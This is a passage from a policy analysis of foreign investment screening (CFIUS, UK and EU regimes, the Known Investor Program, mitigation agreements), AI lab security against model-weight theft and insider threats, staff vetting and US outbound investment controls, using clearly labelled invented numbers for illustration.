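Heifetz thinks CFIUS should step in if, say, intelligence agencies have evidence that a particular European company has Russian or Chinese government funding and wants to buy a US AI company. But he objects to making everyone else file in order to find that buyer. He compares the protection around critical technology to a slice of Swiss cheese "with more holes than cheese". A US company can generally license its technology to a foreigner without CFIUS having any say. And where critical technology makes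 filing mandatory, the parties generally need an export license too, so the filing adds little protection against evaders.

That is a strong reply to the argument about lost know-how but a weak reply to the one about disguise. Before the agencies can act on evidence about the European company's funding, they have to find out who funds it, which Swift and Soh think is very difficult. Intelligence officials dealt with Wright USA regularly and cleared its underwriters to learn about agents' duties, but they did not look into who owned it.

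### The narrow view

Heifetz is a practising CFIUS lawyer, so his clients would gain from lighter rules, although lawyers also earn fees from complicated ones. Grotto, his co-author on the 2025 paper, is at Stanford and served on the National Security Council under Obama and Trump.

Their case depends on the fact that CFIUS could already review every deal that now requires a filing. The rules only take away the parties' choice about whether to file, yet the parties to thousands of deals, mostly with investors from allied countries, have to pay to find out whether they still have that choice.

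According to Heifetz, the statute leaves the critical technology rule to the committee's discretion, and the committee has repeatedly declined to let it lapse or make it less cumbersome.

He also says that clients in Europe who are thinking of opening in the United States keep asking him whether a US presence would mean a CFIUS analysis each time they raise money from foreigners. He tells them yes, and sometimes they decide not to build there. This is one lawyer's anecdote, and companies with a CFIUS problem are the most likely to call him. But if companies often make this decision, the lost investment would not appear in any count of filings.

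#### What counts as critical technology

The export control lists that define critical technology are hundreds of pages long. The main ones are the Munitions List, which covers military items, and the Commerce Control List, which includes many civilian items with possible military uses. If a company's product is on one of the lists, the company must check whether it would need a license to export that product to the investor. If it would, the parties generally must file.

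Heifetz calls this trigger "agnostic" about the investor's nationality, which is somewhat misleading because export licensing depends on the destination. A Chinese investor is therefore more likely to set it off than a German one, but the German investor still has to pay for the analysis and may have to file.

The definition covers both too much and too little. The standard example of its excessive breadth is the encryption quirk, which brings in ordinary software. Nearly all the lawyers Heifetz and Grotto consulted saw this as a burden with no security benefit. Lawyers can't see classified benefits, but Heifetz adds that many government officials also criticize the rule in private. He wrote in 2023 that the definition also left out most of what people would call artificial intelligence.

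The United States had by then put export controls on advanced AI chips, so a company that designed those chips was likely to have critical technology. A company that trained AI models might have none. Even a company that sold an app for expense reports might need a lawyer to determine whether it had any.

The mismatch arises because officials wrote the lists to control exports, and foreign ownership can pose different risks. Kilcrease still thinks CFIUS should normally keep using the lists, because the government should protect a sensitive technology whether a foreigner buys the product or the company, and because businesses then have only one classification system to learn.

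The lawyers agreed on removing encryption but not on what else to change. Several wanted to limit mandatory filing to military technology and some nuclear items. That rule would be far easier to apply, but it would exempt most technologies with both civilian and military uses, presumably including AI chips. CFIUS could still review those deals, and the parties would still have some reason to file voluntarily. Another lawyer suggested going back to industry codes, which CFIUS tried between 2018 and 2020. Yet another would abolish mandatory filing and let CFIUS review any deal with a foreign investor.

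Investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom can already claim an exemption, but few do. According to Heifetz and Grotto, the investor must be headquartered in one of those countries. At least 75% of its directors and board observers must be from those countries, as must every owner of 10% or more. The holders of at least 80% of a private investor, or 50% of a publicly traded one, must be from those countries too. An Australian fund with one Singaporean partner holding 10% would not qualify.

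Many of the lawyers would accept local incorporation, a controlling majority of the board and a majority of the owners. Read literally, those conditions could allow a fund that was 49% Chinese to qualify. The strict conditions are also one of the few obstacles to the front funds in Britain or Canada that Heifetz himself warns about. It is hard for supporters of the narrow view to argue both that disguise is easy and that the tests against it are too demanding.

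Kilcrease defends mandatory filing on the grounds that it lets CFIUS see more of the deals most likely to cause concern. She thinks voluntary filing has generally worked well, because investors want the safe harbor, but it can't guarantee that the committee hears about a sensitive deal before it closes.

She also concedes that the committee was already under strain. It reviewed 229 notices in 2018, and 272 notices and 164 declarations in 2021. Parties withdrew and refiled 8 cases in 2015 and 63 in 2021. Investors from friendly countries wait in the same queue, and staff working through it have less time to look for deals that nobody filed. Broader screening could therefore lead the committee to miss more deals it should catch, unless it gets more staff.

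However, dropping the critical technology rule would not reduce the number of filings by much. Heifetz estimates that mandatory filings were probably far fewer than half of the thousand or so filings made over three years. Most of the savings would go to parties who check the rules and then don't file.

### How Britain and the European Union draw the line

Britain and the EU start from lists of sensitive activities instead of relying mainly on export controls. Both are revising those lists and have had trouble defining AI.

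| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What makes filing mandatory** | Critical technology that needs an export license for the investor, or a foreign government's substantial interest in a sensitive business | Activity in one of 17 sensitive areas | Activity on a common minimum list, to which member states can add |
| **AI** | Only if on an export control list | Planned: companies that create or modify AI systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk or suited to space or defense, and systems based on them |
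| **Whose deals** | Foreign investors, with a narrow exemption for four allies | Acquirers of any nationality, including British ones | Non-EU investors, including through EU subsidiaries |
| **Status in late 2026** | In force | List in force since 2022; revision awaiting legislation | In force; filing duties apply from January 2028 |

The British list includes AI, data infrastructure, energy, communications and synthetic biology. In July 2025 the government proposed to exclude companies that only use off-the-shelf AI as an internal tool, and to cover more kinds of AI development. Some respondents complained that the new definition would still cover routine business.

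Ministers agreed to narrow it further in the UK Government's response to that consultation, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). They plan to exclude companies that use licensed third-party AI, and some of the modification and testing that any business does when it deploys a system. Some respondents asked for a threshold based on computing power, but the planned changes do not include one.

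Ministers refused, however, to narrow the semiconductor category. Respondents had asked them to leave out mature chips and tighten the definition of companies that enable chipmaking. The government called the category "intentionally broad" because chips have military uses and many other critical technologies depend on them. This is a defensible reason to accept more false positives for chips than for AI users. A hostile owner could take little from a company that licenses a chatbot, but may be able to take a lot from a supplier of chip designs.

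The revision also adds water companies. Even so, the government expected its original proposals to change the number of notifications only slightly, by between 10 fewer and 35 more a year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict* notes that the changes still needed secondary legislation at the end of September 2026.

The EU's legislators had much the same argument as the two American camps. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* (2026) describes how the European Parliament wanted to extend mandatory screening to media, farmland and election infrastructure, while the Council, which represents national governments, wanted to stay within the framework of export controls. In the compromise, election infrastructure went onto the mandatory list, along with military and dual-use goods, chips,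 quantum technology, some AI, strategic raw materials, parts of the financial system, and transport, energy and digital infrastructure that a member state considers critical. Media and farmland were left off, although officials must consider them when judging a deal. The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, but its filing requirements apply only from 17 January 2028, and until then national governments decide what to screen.

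The chip category in the Council of the EU's final text is very wide, running from chip design and design software to factory equipment and the rare gases used in fabrication. The AI category looks much narrower because it excludes ordinary machine learning, but it includes AI systems "based on" the listed models. Read literally, that could cover a startup that has built a product on another company's frontier model, which would repeat the American mistake with encryption. Britain plans to exclude companies that only use licensed AI, though a company that modifies the system may still have to notify. The guidelines that the European Commission has promised on the regulation could settle the point before 2028.

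The regulation also addresses disguised foreign investment. It covers purchases through a foreign-controlled EU subsidiary, and officials must treat an opaque ownership structure as a risk factor, according to Baker McKenzie's *European Union council backs major reform of investment screening* (2026). Governments will also need powers to examine deals that nobody filed. The regulation does not require member states to screen greenfield investment, so the gap that concerns Swift and Soh remains unless a member state closes it.

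This breadth is offset by a rule that a member state may prohibit or unwind a deal only when no other measure would address the risk. A harmless investor is therefore more likely to have to file but less likely to lose the deal. Under American policy toward Chinese investors, by contrast, officials look for reasons to allow a purchase of a critical business.

### Where the two views part

A little arithmetic helps to locate the disagreement. Take a mandatory filing rule that applies to a group of deals, and let b be the base rate of harmful deals in the group and H the average harm that each would do. Let n be the share of the harmful deals that the parties file only because of the rule, and h the share of those that reviewers then stop. The rule prevents an average loss of b × n × h × H per deal. If c is the average cost that it adds per deal, including lawyers, delay and lost investment,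 the rule is worth having when

b × n × h × H > c.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one deal in 1,000 is harmful, the rule brings 10% of the harmful deals under review, reviewers stop 90% of those, and the rule costs an average of $20,000 per deal. The rule then pays for itself only if a harmful deal would do more than about $222 million of damage. That threshold falls to about $44 million if the rule brings in half of the harmful deals and rises to about $2.2 billion if it brings in 1%.

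People who favor reviewing few deals have in mind the thousands made by investors from allied countries, where the base rate of hostile deals, b, must be tiny. People who favor reviewing many think that some of those investors are fronts. Kilcrease reports that new Chinese direct investment in the United States fell from $27 billion in 2016 to $294 million in 2021. The first group can conclude that few hostile deals are left to catch, and the second that the money now arrives under different names. The official figures can't settle the disagreement, because successfully disguised Chinese investment would not be recorded as Chinese.

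Limiting review to a few countries, as Kilcrease proposes, is an attempt to raise b. If one deal in 50 from those countries were harmful, the break-even damage in the example would fall from $222 million to $11 million. But the limit also gives hostile investors more reason to hide where they come from, which lowers n. In the example, the limit would still be an improvement unless n fell from 10% to 0.5%. Some hiding is therefore tolerable, but if hiding is as easy as Swift and Soh think, the limit may achieve little without better ownership records. Those records could also help harmless investors, because officials could quickly confirm who they are.

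**The size of the harm.** Trump and Kilcrease think technology can affect the military balance with China, so the harm, H, may be enormous even when a deal is small. Kilcrease admits that assessing the harm becomes speculative when nobody knows yet how a technology will be used. In 2023 she thought US policy might be moving toward treating any Chinese access to key emerging technologies as a risk. If officials adopt that position, they assume H is large and no longer have to explain how a particular startup's work would end up in a weapon.

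Heifetz and Grotto argue that screening can also harm security, since a startup left short of money may never supply the US military. So c includes lost national security as well as lost profit.

Swift and Soh judge the burden of screening mainly by approval times, which affect the few hundred deals that reach the committee, while Heifetz and Grotto count the burden on everyone who has to check the rules. A cost of $20,000 a deal seems trivial compared with the loss from a stolen chip design, but for 10,000 deals a year it adds up to $200 million. Nobody publishes the average cost, so each side can choose an estimate that supports its position.

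The most important disagreement is probably whether the rules catch anything new, since if they don't (n is zero), they are worthless however large the harm. Heifetz sees no sign that mandatory filing has led CFIUS to stop a deal it would not have stopped anyway. But the committee's cases are confidential, so there would be little public sign even if it had. His argument about evaders is also strongest for outright criminals. An investor like Canyon Bridge, which hoped to avoid CFIUS's attention through a legal argument, might well obey a clear duty to file, and a US company that knows it could face a penalty has more reason to insist on filing.

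British figures don't show what a longer list of sensitive areas would catch, because the list did not change between 2023–24 and 2025–26. Over that period, the number of notifications that the government reviewed rose from 847 to 1,220, and the share that it called in for detailed scrutiny stayed at 4.4%, according to RUSI. One would expect that share to fall if the extra filings had all been harmless, but a call-in shows only that the government suspected a risk.

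A better test would be to count the deals that CFIUS stopped or put under conditions and that the parties would not have filed voluntarily. Even that count would leave out the investors, both hostile and harmless, whom the rule deterred.

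## Sorting investors in advance and clearing deals with conditions

There would be less disagreement over how many deals to review if officials could recognize harmless investors quickly. One proposal is to vet investors before they have a deal to file, so officials have fewer questions when a deal comes. Another is to attach conditions to deals that still raise some doubt, which prevents some of the harm without losing the investment. Supporters hope these two measures can reduce false positives without letting more harmful deals through.

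### Exempting investors by country

The United States already exempts some investors from mandatory filing, mainly by nationality. These "excepted investors" are from Australia, Britain, Canada or New Zealand and must pass strict tests on their headquarters, directors and owners.

Few investors use the exemption, partly because they can lose it through no action of their own. If a Japanese pension fund raises its stake in a Canadian investor from 9% to 10%, the Canadian investor no longer qualifies, even though it is no more dangerous than before. Heifetz and Grotto report that investors may have to repeat the analysis of whether they qualify at later funding rounds. Lawyers therefore look for another reason their client doesn't have to file.

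The list of countries is also short. By CFIUS's count, investors from the four exempt countries filed 92 notices between 2023 and 2025, while investors from Japan, France and Germany filed 143. Adding allies to the list would exempt more harmless investors, but being based in an allied country is weak evidence of who controls an investor. CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* mentions a German pharmaceutical company that tried to buy another German company with operations in the United States. CFIUS flagged the deal because the buyer was a subsidiary of a Chinese investment firm.

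### Vetting investors one by one

In May 2025 the Treasury announced the Known Investor Program, a way to judge investors by their own records and connections. Investors would submit detailed information in advance, and CFIUS would draw on it whenever they filed a deal. The Treasury began with a pilot for a small group of frequent filers from different countries, whose names it keeps confidential. In February 2026 it published draft rules and 45 questions for the public in its *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). The program had not opened by September, when *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported the plan to launch it in 2027.

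The draft rules do not formally limit the program to particular countries, as Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) notes. However, they exclude investors with certain ties to the adversary countries that Trump listed in 2025.

| | Excepted investor | Known investor (draft rules) |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefit** | No mandatory filing | Faster review, but the investor still files |
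| **Home** | One of four allied countries | Anywhere outside the adversary countries |
| **Board** | At least 75% from the four countries | No director or officer who lives in an adversary country or is a citizen of one |
| **Owners** | Every owner of 10% or more from the four countries, plus a minimum total share | At most 10% for an adversary government or a company on a US restricted list, and 25% for anyone else from an adversary country |
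| **History with CFIUS** | No past filings needed | Three deals filed in three years and another expected within 12 months |

The draft rules are fairly lenient about ownership but strict about people and equipment. A Sydney fund that is 20% owned by a private Chinese shareholder could qualify, but a fund with one Chinese citizen among its officers could not, even if she had lived in London for thirty years. An investor would also be ineligible if it knew its office network ran on equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company on a US restricted list.

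To count as "known", an investor needs CFIUS to have cleared only one of the three past deals, or to have replied that it could not reach a conclusion from the declaration. The label therefore mostly means that officials have a file on the investor. However, an investor is ineligible if CFIUS has notified it in the past five years of a material misstatement or a material breach of conditions.

Investors that pass these tests then fill in a questionnaire. They must identify everyone with a stake above 5%, describe how their representatives on company boards pass information back, and state how often they have vetoed a company's decisions. They must also certify that the answers are complete and accurate.

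An investor must also use the questionnaire to show "verifiable distance" from adversary countries. It must list its investment partners and funds there, its planned investments for the next 24 months, and any subsidies from those governments. The Treasury has proposed no limit for most of these ties. For example, a manufacturer with factories in Shanghai and Osaka passes the eligibility test, because only investors whose factories are all in adversary countries fail it. But the manufacturer can't tell how much a plan to expand in Shanghai will count against it.

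### Who would gain from the program

Vetting an investor in advance helps officials judge the threat the investor poses, but they still have to assess the vulnerability of each new target. Heifetz and Grotto give the example of an investor that is clearly harmless when buying a fashion company but might need a closer look when buying a cybersecurity company. They suggest that CFIUS approve a known investor's deals within 30 days by default, unless a senior official finds the target too sensitive. The Treasury has promised a more efficient review but no guaranteed result.

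Several law firms doubt that applying is worth the trouble. Gibson Dunn, in a memorandum on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, points out that the questionnaire requires much more information than an ordinary filing, and that foreign banking laws or old contracts may prevent some investors from answering. According to Sidley's *US Treasury Publishes Its Proposal for a Fast Track CFIUS Known Investor* (2026), it was unclear whether the benefits would justify the burden. Officials reply that investors do most of the work only once. Deputy Treasury Secretary Michael Faulkender said that stored information reduces what an investor has to resubmit with each deal, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Announces Development of Fast Track Pilot Program to Streamline Foreign Investments*.

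Both sides may be right about different investors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the questionnaire costs $300,000 to prepare and saves $50,000 on each later filing. An investor breaks even after six filings. At one filing a year, that takes six years, and much of the information will be out of date by then. The Treasury has not yet decided how often investors must update it.

The time savings may also be small, because the investors most likely to qualify probably already get through review quickly. Over the past five years, CFIUS approved about 70% of deals in the first stage of review and more than 90% overall. CSIS reports that some commenters therefore wanted lower filing costs or a presumption that a known investor's deals carry less risk. A presumption would help investors more than a shorter form would, but officials would be more likely to miss a threat if an investor's owners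 or intentions changed after vetting.

The Singapore fund would not qualify for the program if the chip startup were its first American deal. Limiting the program to frequent filers makes administrative sense because officials can reuse what they learn, but it leaves out many of the small funds that delays hurt most. Heifetz and Grotto report that some lawyers would admit any investor that CFIUS had approved in the past two years. Small funds might still benefit if the program freed staff to review other filings.

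The program could also favor well-connected governments. According to Pillsbury, a law firm, Trump's policy names state-owned sovereign wealth funds as intended users of the fast track. These funds must file some deals that private investors don't have to report, so they build up the required history more easily. Investors from the United Arab Emirates filed 61 notices between 2023 and 2025, one more than investors from Japan. According to CSIS, both countries are also among those that have pledged the most investment in the United States. CSIS warns that screening could become politicized as it takes on more economic goals.

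Published eligibility tests give some protection against this, because an investor that fails them can't get into the program by making a large pledge. But the tests don't govern how officials judge a deal once the investor is in. If participants' names stay confidential, outsiders will struggle to tell whether a fund got quick approval because it was safe or because its government had promised a lot of money.

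Swift and Soh worry instead that the program vets only investors who volunteer. A hostile buyer hiding behind an American shell company will stay out. They want the Treasury to exclude investors from more countries, including those whose companies help adversaries evade sanctions, and mention intermediaries in Turkey and Singapore that handle sanctioned oil. If the Treasury excluded Singapore on that basis, a harmless fund there would lose its chance of a faster review because of what some oil traders did. Investors from Singapore filed 43 notices in the same three years, as many as investors from Canada.

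Their main point is sound, but it is a weak argument against the program. Vetting volunteers can't expose hidden owners, but it doesn't have to make them harder to find. It would help catch them only if officials used the time they saved to look for them.

### How conditions work

If CFIUS still had doubts about the Singapore fund, it could set conditions to control what the fund learns. Only authorized employees could access the separate network that holds the chip designs. The fund's director would see budgets and sales forecasts but no design files. A security officer would approve visits by foreign nationals in advance, and the startup might need the government's agreement before moving its data.

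Other conditions limit what an owner can make a company do. The government can require a security director, a government-approved board member who monitors compliance. In a full takeover it can go further and require a proxy agreement, under which the foreign owner gives its votes to approved Americans and keeps the profits. A voting trust does much the same by transferring the shares to trustees. These arrangements take away most of the control a buyer normally pays for. A minority investor can give up influence more simply, as the Emirati company G42 did when it took non-voting shares in the chipmaker Cerebras.

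To protect supply, a company can promise to keep selling to the US government for a fixed period and to consult it before leaving a line of business. Such a promise might have discouraged Kyocera's American subsidiary from withholding ceramics from the Tomahawk program, but it would not have bound the Japanese ministry that gave the order.

Several parties check that a company keeps its promises. The Treasury and at least one other agency oversee each recent agreement. Many agreements also require the US company to hire a monitor, who follows its operations continuously, or an auditor, who usually checks once a year. The company has to report actual and suspected violations, and officials can inspect its records and premises. If they find a breach, they can order a remedy, fine the company or reopen the deal. In 2024, the Treasury issued rules raising the basic maximum fine from $250,000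 to $5 million per violation, and it can be higher for larger deals.

Heifetz and Grotto argue that monitors have a reason to be too strict. An auditor who wants repeat business normally has to avoid annoying the client, but a company generally needs CFIUS's approval to replace this kind of auditor, and officials are unlikely to sympathize with a complaint that the auditor is too zealous. The auditor can therefore keep finding more work at the company's expense. Lawyers who deal with the committee widely agree with this account, but they may be biased because their clients pay for the monitoring. Nobody has published figures on how much monitors cost or how many violations they find.

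In 2025 CFIUS cleared 15 notices with mitigation agreements, about 7% of those filed. It sometimes reports 25 notices with "mitigation measures and conditions", but that figure includes temporary measures and deals that the parties abandoned or the President prohibited. At the end of the year, officials were monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. They made 40 site visits that year, so if each visit covered one of these, each would be visited about once every six years on average. CSIS notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2024 that monitoring was straining the committee's limited resources.

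### Would fewer conditions mean more clearances or more blocks?

In the America First Investment Policy, Trump promised to stop using complex, open-ended mitigation agreements for investments from adversary countries. He said agreements in general should consist of concrete steps that a company can finish by a set date. Gibson Dunn describes the aim as making mitigation less burdensome.

For a buyer from an allied country, that probably means more clearances, or conditions that end sooner. For a Chinese buyer, it could easily mean a block, because the same policy tells officials to restrict Chinese investment in sensitive sectors. Without the option of an agreement, officials would have to either clear a deal that worried them or block it. In the invented examples where conditions were the best choice, clearing the deal was only slightly better than blocking it, and led to roughly three times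 the average loss under conditions.

If CFIUS increasingly uses conditions as political cover, as Heifetz and Grotto say, many conditions do little for security and the country could safely drop them. But without that cover, officials who fear blame might prefer to investigate a deal at length or block it rather than approve it without conditions.

A company can remedy some risks with a one-time change, such as selling a sensitive unit or moving its servers to the United States. Other risks last as long as the investment does. If the Singapore fund's director sits on the startup's board for ten years, he could ask for the chip designs at any time, so the startup would need a rule against sharing them with him for as long as the designs mattered.

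Heifetz and Grotto propose that agreements should lapse after five years unless senior officials renew them. This suits agreements that protect chip designs, which go out of date, better than those that protect a list of undercover intelligence officers or a site beside an air base. With an automatic end date, somebody has to explain why a condition is still necessary, but a busy official might let an important one expire.

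The figures for 2025 don't settle which way the policy is working. CFIUS cleared 15 notices with agreements. The parties withdrew and abandoned another seven, either because CFIUS could find no adequate terms or because they declined the terms it proposed. Officials also ended 23 older agreements or sets of conditions, which suggests they are cutting back on old obligations. But the Nippon Steel agreement gives the government veto rights over major corporate decisions, and those rights are not a task that a company can finish by a set date.

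### What is known about breaches

CFIUS publishes no measure of how much harm its conditions prevent. It issued two formal findings of noncompliance in 2025, both for failure to make a mandatory filing. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Releases CFIUS Annual Report for 2025* also emphasizes enforcement of the filing rules. The annual report mentions no fine for a broken agreement that year, but because it also states that many breaches lead to no penalty, the lack of fines is poor evidence that companies kept their promises.

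The largest known fine is the $60 million that CFIUS announced in 2024 against T-Mobile, which the German company Deutsche Telekom controls. T-Mobile had accepted conditions in 2018 to merge with Sprint. In 2020 and 2021 it failed to prevent unauthorized access to some sensitive data and did not report all of the incidents promptly. T-Mobile blamed technical problems during the merger. The case shows that a company can break an agreement without hostile intent, and that a fine may come years after the data is exposed.

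In another case from 2024, CFIUS imposed an $8.5 million fine after a company's majority shareholders removed all of its independent directors, which left it without a security director and its security committee unable to function. This breach is more worrying because the owners removed the people who were supposed to oversee them.

Both cases show that officials detect some violations, but not what share. Suppose companies were breaking 10% of the 234 agreements. If officials visited 40 at random and every visit to a violator exposed the breach, they would find about four of the 23. They would have to learn about the others from monitors, auditors or the companies.

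The Known Investor Program could make companies less willing to report their own breaches. Under the draft rules, a written notice of a material breach makes an investor ineligible for five years, apparently even if CFIUS imposes no fine. That would give frequent filers a good reason to obey their agreements, but also to keep quiet about any breach they had already committed.

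## Protecting models and chips without screening owners

The conditions CFIUS attaches to a deal, such as a separate network for chip designs, protect a company's secrets from one foreign investor. They may not stop a hacker or a dishonest engineer, and a company with no foreign investor doesn't have to adopt them. The alternative is to protect the technology itself, whoever owns the company. If that worked well enough, officials could leave most harmless investors alone.

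### Losing a model without selling a share

Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are probably the most valuable asset of a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models). Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without paying to train it.

An employee who owns no shares in an AI company may still be able to copy its model weights or learn its plans. Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 after staff found a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the engineer hid it there, which would have required a job at OpenAI but no shares. They also say he communicated with a Saudi royal, as ABC News' *OpenAI employee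 arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports. The charge concerns the recorder, not work for a foreign government. He is out on bond, and his lawyer "looks forward" to defending the case, according to Combs (2026), in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*.

Other would-be insiders lie about who they are. In a filing before its stock market listing, Anthropic warned that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try (Constantin 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

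Outsiders can also get American technology in several ways. Lohn (2026) testified to a congressional advisory commission that China's Communist Party seems to view hacking as "one tool among many" for acquiring it. The party also buys data from vendors and intercepts data in transit. A customer can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, lists distillation among the threats to advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

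Some technology leaves through ordinary sales. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) writes that American companies build specialized training data that Chinese labs buy. He criticizes policymakers for restricting chips but ignoring this trade, which he thinks they could stop under existing law. Better security would not prevent these sales, because the seller is willing. Smugglers can also carry chips across borders, and Chinese companies can rent servers abroad, though a US rule began to restrict such rentals in November 2026.

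Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hostile state has a 30% chance of getting a lab's weights through hackers or employees, and that if those attempts fail, a stake in the lab would give it a further 10% chance. Its total chance is 37%, and blocking the stake lowers that to 30%. If security measures instead halved the chance of success by every route, including the stake, the total would fall to about 19% without blocking any investor.

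Spies may also change their methods. The think tank IAPS (2025) expects foreign actors to target private AI companies more as export controls cut off their access to technology. A state that loses a board seat could likewise put more effort into hacking, and blocking the investment would then achieve even less than the example suggests. But a state that can no longer hack a lab also has more reason to invest in it.

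### Security duties for labs

American labs largely decide for themselves how well to guard their models. The framework for frontier models that Trump ordered in June 2026 is voluntary, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

The labs have strong reasons to protect themselves and have begun to do more. Constantin, summarizing a Financial Times investigation, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and divided its offices with turnstiles. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies to watch for threats among its own staff. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter. OpenAI had hired an FBI veteran to run corporate security more than a year before the recorder appeared. That did not prevent the attempt, but staff found the device about two days after someone installed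 it.

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that protecting the labs is "a national security responsibility, not a private business decision". There is a good economic argument for this. If a rival state steals a model, the lab loses sales, but the country may lose a military advantage. A lab that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little on security.

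Kilcrease's think tank, CNAS (2025), recommended that the government work with companies to raise security requirements for labs and data centers, and that it improve export controls on chips. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure and help companies share information, because no company can defend alone against weaknesses common to them all.

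A legal duty to meet a security standard would fall on a few large developers instead of thousands of investors, and it would protect against thieves of any nationality. The duty would suit smaller companies less well. The chip startup in the Singapore example might have designs worth stealing, but it could hardly afford to guard its buildings and hire former intelligence officers. If the government extended the duty to all such startups, many might prefer to file with CFIUS.

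### Vetting staff by what they can reach

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) proposes a way for labs to keep hiring foreigners while protecting their most sensitive work. It builds on a US export rule that treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which may require a license. Defense contractors and chipmakers manage this with a technology control plan, which is a written set of procedures on who may see what.

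Under the proposal, every lab whose foreign staff might access controlled information would adopt such a plan. The lab would train its staff, secure its buildings and networks, and check its own compliance. It would also log employees' prompts to its internal models and the models' outputs, because ordinary access logs record who opened a file, but a model can generate controlled information that was never in a file.

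The depth of vetting would depend on the damage an employee could do.

| What the employee can do | Proposed vetting |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | A check of the person's status and of government lists |
| Query unreleased models, or test models for weapons-related or hacking abilities | A review of travel, contacts, and business or financial ties to certain countries |
| Move raw weights or disable safeguards | More rigorous scrutiny, which for the most sensitive jobs could include a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and criteria that the government uses for security clearances |

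California law complicates background checks on lab staff. Employers that commission certain background reports must disclose the nature of the inquiry, get the person's written consent and let the person request a copy, so a suspected spy could learn what investigators know. Under the proposed solution, federal agencies would keep the sensitive intelligence and give the lab only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override the state's procedures for a narrow set of jobs.

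Vetting would not remove the need for licenses. Export rules let labs share some technology with nationals of partner countries without a license, but have no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. Each application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work while it is pending. US policy is to deny Chinese nationals licenses for technology on the military list, so labs would probably have to exclude them from tests designed to draw out weapons-related answers.

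A blanket ban on foreign staff would do far more harm. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Simon (2026), writing about universities, calls exclusion by nationality "strategic self-harm" because it drives talent elsewhere and encourages China to build its own capacity. The Federation of American Scientists similarly argues that a scientist who loses a federal research grant on security grounds still has the idea and may take it to a foreign government.

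Even careful vetting will produce many false positives, because spies are rare. Suppose that two of a lab's 2,000 employees are spies, and that a deep review flags 90% of spies and 5% of everyone else. If the lab reviews all its staff, it will catch 1.8 spies on average and flag about 100 harmless people. If it reviews only the 100 people with the most dangerous access, it will flag about five harmless people.

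The OpenAI case shows a weakness in graded vetting. The engineer was not authorized to attend meetings in the executive conference room, so vetting based on his official access might have treated him as a low risk. Graded vetting depends on doors and networks that limit people to the access they have been granted.

### Screening American investment abroad

Outbound investment screening restricts what a country's own investors may do in adversary countries. It is meant to keep American money, and the advice and contacts that come with it, from helping a rival build technology for its military. Outbound screening can't stop anyone from stealing an American model, so it can only supplement lab security and inbound screening.

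The American outbound investment program began with an executive order by President Biden in 2023, and its rules took effect in January 2025. They cover investment in Chinese companies that work on chips, quantum technology or AI. Americans must notify the Treasury of some investments and may not make others. The Treasury received about 100 notifications in roughly 21 months, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026).

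In December 2025 Congress wrote the program into statute with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which extends it to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The announcement *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026) lists five sectors in the law: chips, AI, quantum technology, supercomputing and hypersonic systems. The Treasury has the power to add others, and its proposed rule of October 22, 2026 would add biotechnology.

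The proposal's biggest change for AI is a flat ban on American investment in covered companies that develop any AI system, a term defined broadly enough to include agent software, robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. The existing rule distinguishes AI systems by intended use and the computing power used to train them. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) explains that the Treasury would drop these tests because AI is advancing too fast for a single benchmark to identify advanced models.

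For hardware, the proposal keeps the distinction between banned and notifiable investments. It would ban investment in high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and in optical components for AI data centers. Investors would have to report deals involving the links between processors in high-performance computers, or any chip the bans don't cover. A notifiable deal would be banned if the target or an affiliate were on certain government lists, including the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

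The Treasury also wants to make it harder for a Chinese company to escape the rules by moving its headquarters. It had struggled to justify reviewing an American venture capital firm's investment in Manus, a Chinese AI startup that moved to Singapore. Under the proposal, the rules could cover a company because of where it mainly does business, or because a Chinese person can direct its management by contract.

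Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, report that the Treasury's proposed rule would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exempt many financial investments, including stock purchases. The public can comment until December 7, 2026, and the law requires a final rule by March 13, 2027.

A flat ban is easier to apply than a computing threshold but will catch more harmless deals. A Chinese startup that uses AI to grade homework would be off limits along with one that builds military drones. Blocking a harmless deal may be more tolerable here than in inbound screening, because an American fund can usually invest its money elsewhere, while an American startup that loses its only investor may close. The ban would achieve little if European funds supplied the money instead. Rhodium Group expects Washington to press its trading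 partners to adopt similar rules.

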